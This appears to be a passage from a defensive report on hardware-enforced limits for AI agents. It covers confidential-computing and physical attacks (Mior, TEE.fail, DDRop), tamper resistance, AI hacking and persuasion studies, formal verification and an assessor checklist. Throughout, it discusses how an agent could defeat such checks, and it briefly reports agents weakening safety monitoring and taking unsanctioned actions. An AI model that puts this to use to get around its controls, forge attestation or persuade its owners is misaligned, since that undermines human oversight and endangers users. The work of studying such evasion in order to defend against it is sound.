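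Two other attacks from 2026 had weaker requirements than Mior. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes one that requires only hypervisor privileges and always succeeds. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes one that lets a malicious host interfere with a program running inside a protected machine.

| Attack | Privilege needed | Result | AMD processors | AMD's response |
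|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Control of the host | Changed data and control of the protected machine | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Updates released, according to AMD |
| Staleus, August 2026 | Hypervisor | Memory read and changed in 100% of attempts | Confirmed on Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Advisory issued |
| Mior, November 2026 | Hypervisor, firmware and an add-in device | Memory read and changed in 1,000 of 1,000 attempts, and attestation forged | Confirmed on Zen 5, possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Security firmware dated 12 August, with platform firmware for server makers planned for December |
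| Skyfall, November 2026 | Hypervisor | Limited data read | EPYC server processors | Processor update dated 12 August, with platform firmware for server makers planned for November |

The statement about StackWarp updates comes from *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026), an announcement by the research institute CISPA. Owners depend on their computer's maker to pass on the firmware, so AMD's dates are the earliest a machine could be safe. AMD plans to release the Mior and Skyfall fixes even later for its embedded chips, which are the ones most likely to be in a device.

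AMD treats attacks like Staleus as violations of what SEV-SNP is meant to guarantee and responds with advisories and updates, whereas it has declared physical attacks out of scope. But new software attacks keep appearing, and members of the Mior team had already broken the same start-up process with RMPocalypse in October 2025 and Fabricked in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that Fabricked also gave a malicious host full access to protected memory and let it forge attestation.

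### What carries over from servers to devices

None of the four attacks in the table would work unmodified on a phone or robot that uses TrustZone, because all four exploit details of AMD's processors. Schlüter and Shinde say that Staleus doesn't apply to Intel TDX or Arm CCA either, since neither relies on a separate security processor as AMD's design does.

The underlying problem may carry over. Mior, Staleus and Fabricked all exploit the interconnect, the internal wiring that carries data between the parts of a chip. AMD built it for speed and flexibility and let the firmware and hypervisor configure it. That was reasonable until AMD designed SEV-SNP to treat both as hostile. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* argues that the settings span dozens of components and are too complex to test exhaustively or verify formally at scale.

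TrustZone also relies on a chip's internal wiring to block forbidden requests, and phone chips combine many components too. These similarities give the home robot's designer a reason to ask the chip maker which software can change the wiring's settings after start-up, though they don't show that phone chips have the same kind of flaw.

The results apply directly to a dedicated computer with an AMD server processor. An agent that could forge the computer's attestation report could get the company's server to sign releases with the approval check missing. The server should also check the version of AMD's security firmware in the report and reject machines that lack the fixes.

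The number of published attacks is a poor guide to which TEE is safest. Several expert teams study AMD's confidential virtual machines, while phone makers often keep their TEE software secret and hard to analyse, so a phone TEE may have no published flaws only because few people have examined it.

### Attacks that change a model's answers

An attacker may ignore the check and corrupt the model instead. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated an attack on the infrastructure beneath an AI model. Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, writes that such an attack could affect the model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, reports that the model can then give users faulty and dangerous answers.

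Eclypsium sells products that look for this kind of compromise, so it benefits if the danger seems large. The demonstration is still a useful warning about gates that rely on a language model's judgement. Someone who can alter the model's answers can make it approve a harmful command without changing the gate's rules. A fixed comparison of $400 with $50 gives the same result whatever the model produces, as long as the attacker can't also alter the comparison.

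### How hard it is to get the required privilege

Most recent attacks on TEEs require root access or higher privileges, which is a good reason not to be too alarmed by them. An agent with a restricted account would first have to find another flaw to gain that access. An agent inside a virtual machine would have to escape it before trying any attack that needs hypervisor access, and to use Mior it would also need control of the firmware.

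Root access is the weakest of these barriers. Owners often give a coding agent administrator rights because it needs them to install software. Robots can also be easy to take over. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the Go2 robot dog and the G1 humanoid. Anyone within Bluetooth range could gain root without a password, and a compromised robot could spread the attack to others nearby. Unitree said soon afterwards that it had completed most of the fixes.

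That flaw did not involve a TEE, but it gave an outsider the kind of access that the attack on the Xiaomi phone required. The home robot's designer should therefore assume that an attacker may well get root.

Firmware is a stronger barrier if the computer accepts only signed updates and the owner installs them promptly. It can still fail, as the 18-year-old flaw in EDK II showed. Staleus needed no control of the firmware, so this barrier wouldn't have stopped it.

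### Verified isolation software and certification

The best evidence for software isolation comes from seL4, a microkernel of roughly 10,000 lines. In 2009, its developers completed a computer-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires. Later proofs showed that the kernel isolates programs from one another when their permissions are set correctly.

It has also withstood deliberate attacks. In a US military research programme, professional attackers received full control of one Linux virtual machine on the mission computer of an autonomous Boeing helicopter, but couldn't break out of it to interfere with the flight. An agent that controls Linux on a robot would be in much the same position, so this test is more relevant here than most tests of TEEs.

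A proof covers only what its authors included in it. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware behaves as described, and Mior and Skyfall broke that kind of assumption on AMD's chips. A proof also can't correct bad permissions. The Xiaomi phone used a different microkernel without such a proof, but a program with permission to access all of memory would defeat a verified kernel too.

In 2022, researchers from Columbia University and Arm proved the security of a prototype of the firmware that manages protected machines in CCA, Arm's newer design. This is encouraging for future devices, although a manufacturer's final version may differ from the prototype.

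Phones already have one certified alternative to TrustZone. In August 2025, Google announced that pKVM, a small hypervisor that runs protected virtual machines on Android, had reached level 5, the highest level of the SESIP certification scheme for connected devices. Certification at this level includes testing against highly skilled, well-funded attackers. The certificate is stronger evidence than a maker's own assurance, but it covers pKVM and not the trusted applications in the same phone's secure world.

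A designer could put the phone assistant's spending check in one of these protected machines, where the main Android system can't read or change it. The check would run alongside far fewer other programs there than in the secure world. The payment key should still be in the secure element, because pKVM shares the main processor with everything else on the phone.

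## Physical attacks and tamper resistance

A secure element keeps the home robot's payment key away from software on the main processor, but someone who takes the robot apart may still reach the key. Tamper resistance is how well a device withstands, detects or responds to that kind of interference. Physical attacks come in three main kinds:

- **Observing memory traffic:** the attacker records data as it passes between the processor and its separate memory chips.
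- **Disturbing power or timing:** the attacker briefly upsets the chip's voltage or clock so that it makes a mistake, such as skipping a security check.
- **Opening the chip:** the attacker removes the packaging and reads or alters the circuits inside.

### Enclosures, meshes and key erasure

A sealed enclosure of metal or hard resin slows an attacker down. More expensive devices add a detection mesh, a net of very fine conductors around the electronics. Drilling or cutting changes the current in the mesh, and a small circuit with its own battery then erases the keys before the attacker can read them. Sensors can trigger the same erasure if the voltage or temperature leaves its normal range.

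Erasing the payment key is a good outcome, because the thief gets nothing and the owner can register a new key with the bank. But a false alarm also erases the key, so a hard knock or a flat battery could leave the robot unable to shop.

Erasing secrets protects the speed limit less effectively, because a motor needs only current to run. The designer could make the drives run only with signed permission from the safety controller, and have the controller erase its key when someone opens the housing. That would stop the arm, but an owner who has gone this far could also install drives that don't require permission.

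Buyers can compare products using FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for hardware and software that protects keys. It has four levels:

| Level | Physical protection | Effect if the robot's payment module met this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | Little stands in the way of someone who opens the robot |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering | The owner may notice afterwards |
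| 3 | A strong enclosure, with key erasure if someone opens a cover or door | Opening the cover destroys the key |
| 4 | Detection on every side, and protection against abnormal conditions and induced faults | Breaking in from any direction destroys the key |

A product's overall level is its lowest score across several areas, such as how it identifies users, so its physical score may be higher than its overall level. A buyer should therefore ask for the physical score separately.

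Some protection is also moving into the chips themselves. AMD is building defences for the back of the chip into its silicon, according to *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026).

### The IBM 4758 and its command interface

The IBM 4758 was a security module that banks used to guard keys, including those that protect cash-machine PINs. It had a mesh, a resin casing and key erasure. In 1998 its hardware reached level 4 of FIPS 140-1, an earlier version of the standard.

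In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from an IBM 4758 security module by exploiting a flaw in the commands it accepted, without breaking into its casing. A dishonest bank employee with the right permission would have needed about 20 minutes with the module, some computing time afterwards and less than $1,000 of equipment. IBM released corrected software in early 2002. The module's certificate had covered the hardware and its basic software, but not the banking program that contained the flaw.

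The home robot's secure element could fail in the same way. A strong casing keeps the payment key inside, but the chip's commands determine what anyone can do with the key. If one of those commands raises the $50 limit without asking for a fingerprint, a hijacked agent can get past the limit without any tools. A designer should check whether a chip's certificate covers the program that enforces the limit.

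Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn warned against relying on tamper resistance in *Tamper Resistance: A Cautionary Note* (1996). They reported that attackers routinely broke smartcards. They also described an attack on a processor that a government signals agency had called the most secure generally available. The attack targeted the connection between the processor and its encrypted memory, without opening the chip.

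Anderson and Kuhn advised engineers to design systems that could survive the loss of a moderate number of devices. Their advice applies to any maker that sells thousands of robots to people who can open them.

### TEE.fail and the falling cost of observing memory

Almost thirty years later, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked the same kind of connection in modern servers. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. For their attack, TEE.fail, they built a setup from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, and they say computer hobbyists could do the same. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which the owner of a machine usually has.

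The attack affects three companies' products:

- **Intel SGX and TDX:** the researchers extracted attestation keys. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned.
- **AMD SEV-SNP:** the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 server processor. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from a hostile hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the memory from someone with access to the wires.
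- **NVIDIA Confidential Computing:** the researchers presented another computer's attestation as their own. They could then run AI workloads with no protection while appearing to have it.

The last result matters for systems such as KNOX, which combines Intel TDX with a protected NVIDIA processor to produce evidence for regulators. Someone who runs such a system on their own premises could have a reason to falsify that evidence and the physical access to try.

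These servers always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so repeated patterns can reveal information. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), fixing this underlying weakness requires changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't make this change by updating existing processors.

Intel's older SGX design for consumer computers resisted this type of attack because its encryption changed with every write. Intel dropped that protection when it expanded the encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A check on an agent needs far less memory. The home robot's spending check and running total can fit in memory inside the secure element, where they don't travel over an exposed connection.

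### How one extracted key affects other devices

Attestation depends on the signing key staying inside a genuine processor. An attacker who extracts the key can use any computer to sign a report describing any software, and the server will see a valid signature from a genuine processor. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel key from a machine with fully trusted, up-to-date status, so even a server that required the latest updates would have accepted their forgeries.

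If the company server signs software releases only for computers with the approval check, a key stolen from an unrelated machine could let a computer without the check pass as one that has it. The attacker would not need to touch the company's own computer. The maker can revoke a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft.

A secret shared by many devices is even more dangerous. Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of $57 million, kept one master key in the protected memory of every computer that validated its transactions. The researchers extracted a private key from one of these computers and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data.

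Some operators have responded by accepting only particular processors that they know are in secure buildings. A home robot isn't in a secure building, but if the bank has registered each robot's own key, a thief who extracts one robot's key can impersonate only that robot.

### How DDRop changes what the processor reads

TEE.fail observes memory traffic, while DDRop, made public in September 2026, alters what the memory holds. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small device that drops some of a server's writes to memory, so the processor reads old data and treats it as current.

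This works because the servers' encryption doesn't provide freshness (proof that data is the latest version), so old data still decrypts correctly. AMD aims to stop other software from feeding old data to a protected machine, but this goal doesn't cover physical attacks.

Freshness is essential for any limit that depends on a running total. Suppose the home robot has spent $140 of its $150 allowance. If the recorded total could return to an earlier value of zero, the robot could spend another $150. This is another reason to keep the total inside the secure element.

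The attacker must control the server's software and needs one brief visit to install the device. The rest of the attack happens in software. On Intel TDX, the researchers read and changed a protected machine's memory. They could also switch a victim's machine into a debugging mode, copy its memory and restore the original data without the victim noticing.

DDRop also forges attestation. A TEE.fail attacker extracts the key from the processor and can then sign reports anywhere, whereas a DDRop attacker leaves the key in place and gets the genuine processor to sign a false description of a machine that the attacker controls. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that reading a victim's memory and switching on debugging worked only in TDX's default mode. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that the forgery also works in the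 stricter mode.

Equipment for attacks on server memory is now cheap:

| Attack | Year | Equipment cost | Result | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 2024 | Under $10 | Forged attestation and hidden access to machines protected by AMD SEV | AMD rated it medium severity and added a check at start-up |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | $50 | Encrypted memory corrupted or replaced with old data on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Out of scope for both makers |
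| TEE.fail | 2025 | Under $1,000 | Keys extracted | Out of scope for both makers |
| DDRop | 2026 | $159 | Protected memory changed and, on Intel TDX, attestation forged | Both makers had advance notice and already excluded attacks of this type |

The BadRAM figure comes from ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. Battering RAM affects only the older DDR4 memory, according to The Hacker News (2025). These prices don't include the researchers' labor, and the DDRop figure covers only parts, at the price for a batch of ten.

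A chip maker may still respond to an attack that its threat model excludes. In December 2025, AMD released firmware against another attack that required physical access, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also classifies that attack as outside the threat model.

De Meulemeester and colleagues say that owners of ordinary laptops and phones needn't worry about DDRop, which targets cloud servers. But a phone or robot may not resist physical attacks any better. TrustZone, for example, doesn't itself encrypt the secure world's memory. If a robot's memory chips are separate from the processor on the circuit board, its designer needs to check whether the processor encrypts the data it sends to them.

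### Phones, a console and a car's computer

Researchers have also broken into devices that people keep at home or carry with them:

| Device | Year | Access | Cost or effort | Result | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Autopilot computer | 2023 | The computer itself | About €600 in tools and several months | Full administrator rights, with code, user data and keys extracted | Tesla had no press office to comment on a related attack |
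| A phone with a MediaTek processor | 2025 | The phone in hand | Work by a specialist laboratory | Complete control at the highest privilege level | MediaTek considered the attack out of scope for a consumer chip |
| The original Xbox One | 2026 | The console in hand | New tools and 100,000 to millions of restarts | Unsigned software running at every level | No update can repair the affected consoles |

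The Autopilot case is the closest to an embodied agent, because the attacked computer runs the car's driver-assistance software. Researchers from the Technical University of Berlin presented the attack at a congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association. According to the abstract, CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat*, the attack gave them root privileges. The cost comes from Hackread's *Researchers Crack Tesla Autopilot with 'Elon Mode,' Access Critical Data*, and the time comes from Keysight (2024), a maker of test equipment.

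The researchers argued that Tesla's protection also stopped outsiders from getting camera recordings that could help explain crashes. A home robot could present the same problem after an accident. Its maker can avoid this by giving investigators a way to read the logs without removing the limits.

Some of the same researchers had attacked Tesla's infotainment system earlier in 2023. They obtained a key that identifies the car to Tesla, and the attack could let owners use features they hadn't paid for, according to Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free*. The attacker in this case is the device's owner, as it would be if someone tampered with their own robot to make it faster.

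The phone attack in the table comes from Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025). Ledger's researchers gained complete control by disturbing the chip's operation. The company sells separate devices for storing keys, so it benefits if phones look unsafe, but its result is consistent with the others.

In March 2026, another attack on a phone took about 45 seconds. Genfinity (2026), a cryptocurrency news site, reports that researchers with a laptop and a cable could exploit a flaw in how the Nothing CMF Phone 1 starts up to decrypt its storage and work out its PIN. They needed physical possession of the phone but did not have to open it.

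PINs on PCs have had a similar problem. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, can require a PIN when a computer starts. *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that flaws in some PCs cut the longest time needed to guess a six-digit PIN from 19 years to 20 days, or from about ten minutes per guess to less than two seconds. The vulnerable AMD machines probably need new firmware, while those with the affected Winbond chips need new hardware. At the same speed, guessing an eight-digit PIN would take up to five and a half years, so two more digits would give the owner of the dedicated computer much more protection.

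### The defenders' case

Device makers have good reasons to treat physical attacks as less urgent than attacks over the internet. A physical attack takes skill, time and possession of the device, often affects only one unit, and may leave traces. Published cases support some of these reasons better than others.

Breaking the Xbox One's security took skill. The console had resisted public attacks for more than twelve years, and *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that the researcher, Markus Gaasedelen, had to develop new tools to see what was happening inside it. Judging by the number of restarts reported in Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One*, the attack also took a great deal of patience.

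But a second attacker may need much less skill than the first. DDRop's designs and software are public, so others don't have to repeat the research. A designer should therefore expect that an attack requiring an expert today will become easier during a robot's ten or fifteen years of use.

**Time.** The Berlin team spent months developing its attack on Autopilot, but carrying out a known attack can be much quicker. The phone attack took 45 seconds, and someone can install the DDRop device in minutes. A thief who has taken a robot home can work for as long as they like. A slow attack is a problem for the thief mainly when a guard is watching the device or when the owner can quickly cancel whatever the thief wants.

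Every case in the two tables requires some physical access, except for some versions of BadRAM. This requirement rules out most attackers and is the defenders' strongest argument, but it gives no protection against the device's owner and little against a repairer or previous owner. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and government-compelled access.

An attack that at first requires physical access may later need only software, as *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes has already happened with some attacks on memory. The paper also presents a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation key on an older generation of AMD server processors. A maker that excludes physical access from its threat model can therefore leave in place a weakness that remote attackers learn to use.

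These attacks mostly compromise one unit at a time. The Berlin team extracted a key unique to one Autopilot computer, according to *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*. The Xbox attack works only on the original model, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*, and must succeed on each console separately. TEE.fail is the exception, because attackers can use keys stolen this way to vouch for other machines.

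An attack on one unit can reveal software that every unit runs. The Xbox attack lets people decrypt the console's firmware and study it. On a robot, the same access could help someone find a flaw they can exploit remotely across the whole model range. The maker can reduce the damage by giving each robot its own keys and by designing the constraint so that it doesn't depend on keeping its code secret.

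TEE.fail's equipment was bulky and required slowing the memory, which someone might notice. DDRop's equipment is small and works at full memory speed, and the attacked machine's software showed no sign of tampering. A technician who opened the server could still find the extra hardware.

A broken seal helps only if someone looks at it. Banks and data centres can inspect their equipment regularly, but few people will check the inside of a home robot, and an owner who has removed the speed limit won't report the broken seal. Seals are more useful when a robot changes owners or comes in for repair, because a technician who sees a broken seal can test the speed limit before handing the robot over.

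The home robot's two limits need different amounts of protection. The payment key is worth storing in a secure element that has been independently tested against physical attack, and the bank can cancel the key, which removes much of the remaining risk. For the speed limit, a closed housing and a switch that cuts motor power when someone opens it would stop casual tampering at low cost. A determined owner with tools could still get past both, and a level 4 casing around the controller wouldn't stop them from replacing the controller.

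## Judging the limit against a capable AI agent

Laboratories that certify tamper resistance usually rate an attack by the skill, time and equipment a person would need. An AI agent can have expert skill, work around the clock and already be running on the device, so a rating based on human attackers may overstate how well the device would resist one. An agent could try to get around a limit by running code, persuading people or handling objects. Public evidence of these abilities is strong for running code, indirect for persuasion and thin for handling objects.

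Much of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told a model to attack something, so it shows ability rather than inclination. But agents have also worked against controls without such instructions, as Palisade's robot dog did. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes agents that took unsanctioned action directed at real people during a July 2026 test.

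### Code the agent can run

In April 2026, Anthropic published security tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it first released only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to gain unauthorised access, and had a working one the next morning.

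Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a repeat of the experiment, though the test left out some of the browser's defences. Other results bear more directly on devices:

| Target | Result | What it means for a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, from a program already on the machine | Root access in nearly a dozen cases, by combining up to four flaws | A restricted account may not keep an agent restricted |
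| Linux, over a network | Flaws found, but no working exploit after several thousand scans | Layered defences held, but an on-device agent is already past the network |
| Known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025 | Working exploits in more than half of 40 attempts | A device that receives updates late is at risk |
| A program that runs virtual machines | One flaw found, but no working exploit | A monitor outside the agent's virtual machine would have survived this attempt |
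| Smartphone firmware | Flaws that gave root access | A designer should assume the agent can control the main operating system |

One of the Linux exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

These are the developer's own results, and more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed when Anthropic published them, so outsiders could check very few. AISI tested the model separately, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

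Some software is also more secure than the headlines suggest. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, reports that Mythos found a single vulnerability in the program. He calls the publicity around the model a successful marketing stunt.

Apparently nobody has published a test in which a model, working alone, broke into the secure element or safety controller of a finished device. The closest evidence concerns the software around those components, such as CVE-2026-97631, a start-up flaw that AI models found.

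Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that impose a hard barrier from those that only make an attack tedious. They expect the second kind to weaken because a model can do tedious work quickly. Keeping the home robot's code secret only makes an attack tedious, while a relay that interrupts the motor current is a hard barrier. Software defences can be harder to classify. Carlini and colleagues count the random placement of the kernel in memory as a hard barrier, but Mythos Preview got past it by using a second flaw.

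A designer also has to consider models that don't exist yet. AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber skills. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and although the largest may be too big for a phone, a dedicated computer could run some of them. A robot sold today may run a much more capable model within a few years.

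### Apple's memory protection on the M5

In May 2026, the security company Calif announced that its researchers had defeated Memory Integrity Enforcement on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. This protection, which Calif says Apple spent five years building, combines hardware and software to stop attackers from exploiting memory errors, such as a program writing outside the space it was given.

Bruce Dang found the flaws on 25 April, and by 1 May the team had a working exploit that went from an ordinary user account to root access. Mythos Preview helped find the two flaws and assisted throughout the exploit's development. It found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, but Calif says getting past such a new protection still took human expertise, so the result is evidence about experts working with a model rather than an agent working alone.

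A memory protection makes flaws in the operating system harder to exploit, whereas a TEE is supposed to keep its contents safe even after an attacker has taken over the operating system. Calif's announcement doesn't describe any attack on the Secure Enclave, where Apple devices hold their keys. A payment limit enforced there could have survived, but one enforced by macOS could not be trusted once the attacker had root.

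Calif writes that the protection "was never meant to be hacker-proof", since its purpose is to make attacks more expensive. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, published about two months after the announcement, says that Apple fixed the two flaws in macOS 26.6. An assessor should ask whether a protection is meant to be impossible to bypass or only to make exploitation harder, which is a much weaker promise.

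### People the agent can persuade

The agent could get around the home robot's $50 purchase limit by talking the owner into raising it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive current models are in nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people.

In one experiment, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI moved them 4.6 points further. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI by about 21 pence.

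The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provided. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

These results support keeping the agent's words off the approval screen. The secure element could show only the shop and the amount, in a fixed format. The agent could still try to persuade the user elsewhere, and even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a coached debater.

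The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. This decline helps little if the owner has already raised the limit, because the new setting lasts until someone changes it back. The designer could make every increase expire after a week.

Agreeing with a policy or giving away a few pence is much easier than opening a robot and disabling its speed limit. The participants were also strangers to the AI, whereas an owner may have relied on the same agent for years. Apparently no published experiment has tested whether an agent can talk its owner into removing a hardware limit.

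Persuading the owner would help the agent only if the owner can defeat the speed limit. If that takes just a screwdriver and an online video, a willing owner may be all the agent needs. The agent could also try to persuade someone who signs updates at the manufacturer. Requiring two people to approve each update makes this harder but not impossible.

### Objects the agent can handle

Robots can already do some of the physical work that tampering requires, but nobody appears to have publicly shown an agent using a robot to disable its own hardware limit.

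Agents can also ask people to do things for them. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents looked for flaws in the firmware of small devices. One agent asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, which records radio traffic, to check a suspected flaw. This was a reasonable request in authorised work. The researchers also found the agents couldn't identify flaws reliably unless people told them how to validate their findings.

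An agent without a robotic arm can still have some physical influence if someone is willing to act on its advice. AI advice might also reduce the skill a person needs for a physical attack, but no public study seems to have measured this for protected chips. Until one does, an assessor should assume that anyone who regularly handles the device may help the agent, and check whether the limit holds against that person.

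### The case that intelligence doesn't matter

A more capable agent is better at finding mistakes, but a small enough check may not contain any. Suppose the home robot's safety controller receives a speed reading with 4,096 possible values and a yes-or-no signal for whether someone is near. If its decision depends only on these, there are 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 possible inputs. At a thousand tests per second, a laboratory could try them all in about eight seconds. If the controller responds correctly every time, no agent can find an input that makes it respond wrongly.

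A physical interlock gives the agent even less to work with, because no amount of intelligence makes a motor turn without current.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, extend this reasoning to much larger systems. They argue that no AI can do what is provably impossible, and propose that hardware should refuse to act unless it has a proof that the action is safe:

1. People write a formal specification, an exact description of what the system may do.
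2. An AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Nobody has to trust this AI.
3. A small, separate program checks every step of the proof. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker with only 300 lines of code.
4. Secure hardware runs the program only if the proof is valid.

They also argue that nothing weaker than a proof is enough. If a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that way. The claim that a violation must exist relies on a theorem in logic, but the claim that an AI may find it is a prediction. Mythos Preview failed to exploit the network flaws it found in Linux, although Linux as a whole has no proof of safety.

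The best practical support comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a computer-checked proof. Heiser (2026) points out in *seL4* that even a small kernel needs such a proof, since researchers have found critical flaws in several unverified commercial microkernels. Proofs used to take years of expert work, but AI has become much better at writing them since 2023, so makers of safety controllers have less reason to go without one.

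### What a proof has to assume

A proof applies to a description of the system, which may differ from the real system. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that even after proving an AI safe within a model of the world, someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

For the home robot, the proof would rest on at least three such models:

- **The hardware.** The chip must execute the safety controller's program correctly, which is the kind of assumption that Mior broke, and the relay must open when told to.
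- **The sensors.** The proof can show that the arm slows down whenever the sensor reports a person. It can't show that the sensor will detect a child under a blanket.
- **The people.** Someone chose 0.5 m/s as the limit, and someone may be able to change it. A proof of the program doesn't show that the number is safe or that the person with permission to change it can't be persuaded.

Tegmark and Omohundro recognise much of this. They list trustworthy sensors and proofs that a device will detect tampering among the unsolved research problems, and they warn that an AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people in charge of dangerous facilities.

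In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) is sceptical that proofs will soon give strong guarantees about machines in the physical world, such as drones. A commenter replied that engineers only have to verify systems they design to be verifiable, and that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. This is a good argument when the machine is simple, but a guarantee about a machine in a living room may also depend on where the people are, which nobody can work out from the laws of physics alone.

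A system may also remain unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as proven, as Anjana Rajan writes in her keynote abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026). For example, the home robot's speed check and payment check could both be correct, and the robot could still slowly block a fire exit with a $45 parcel.

The disagreement is largely about scale. The assumptions behind a fixed speed cap might fit on a page, and engineers can test most of them. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of a rule against harm is necessarily incomplete, and works instead on safety bounds that hardware can enforce. A designer can reasonably rely on a proof for the speed comparison while treating the sensor as the weaker part.

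### Defenders with the same tools

Hardware makers can use the same AI tools as attackers to find flaws. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to examine three open-source projects that develop roots of trust, the components on which secure boot and attestation depend. One of the projects, OpenTitan, ships in Chromebooks.

Mjolnir gives its agents a short description of what each project is meant to protect and whom it trusts. Some agents look for flaws, and another tries to refute their findings. Another then tries to reproduce each surviving flaw on the project's own test system. Maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown flaws. Some are missing safeguards that would matter only if an attacker had another ability, such as physical access.

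This work is most valuable before the chip goes into production, while the maker can still correct its read-only memory and circuits. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition. That forecast depends on makers delivering fixes, and a robot past its support date no longer gets them.

A clean scan is weak evidence that no flaws remain. When MacDonald and colleagues tested Mjolnir on 34 known flaws, it found 10 with one model and 17 with a stronger one. In five repeated runs with the weaker model, 16 of the 25 issues they tracked appeared only once. An assessor should ask how many scans the maker ran, with which models, and what happened to the findings that reviewers dismissed.

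### A checklist for the assessor

What counts as failure depends on the part being tested. If a tester gets past the check through software even once in 1,000 attempts, the limit fails, because an agent can probably repeat the attack on every robot of that model.

A sensor will always make some mistakes, so the assessor needs to set a maximum error rate. If a laboratory runs *n* independent trials without a miss, it can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 trials, that limit is about 0.1%. The figure applies only to conditions like those in the trials, so a test with adults in good light doesn't show how often the sensor misses children in the dark.

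| Question | Evidence from the maker | Independent test | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom must the limit hold against? | The exact rule, and a threat model that gives the agent full control of the main operating system | A comparison of the threat model with the way people will use the device | The maker excludes an opponent who matters |
| Does every restricted action pass through the check? | A diagram of every route to motor power or the payment key | A laboratory examination of a finished device | One route that avoids the check |
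| Can the agent change the limit? | Every connection and command that can alter it, and who may use each one | A security test by outside experts who start with root access and use current AI tools | One unauthorised change |
| Is the check correct? | Its code, and a proof or complete test record with all assumptions listed | A repeat of the proof or tests, and a review of the assumptions | A wrong result, or an assumption that is false on this device |
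| Does it act in time? | The longest reaction time, and the performance level for broken parts | Measurements with the main computer busy, frozen and switched off | A stop later than the safe distance allows |
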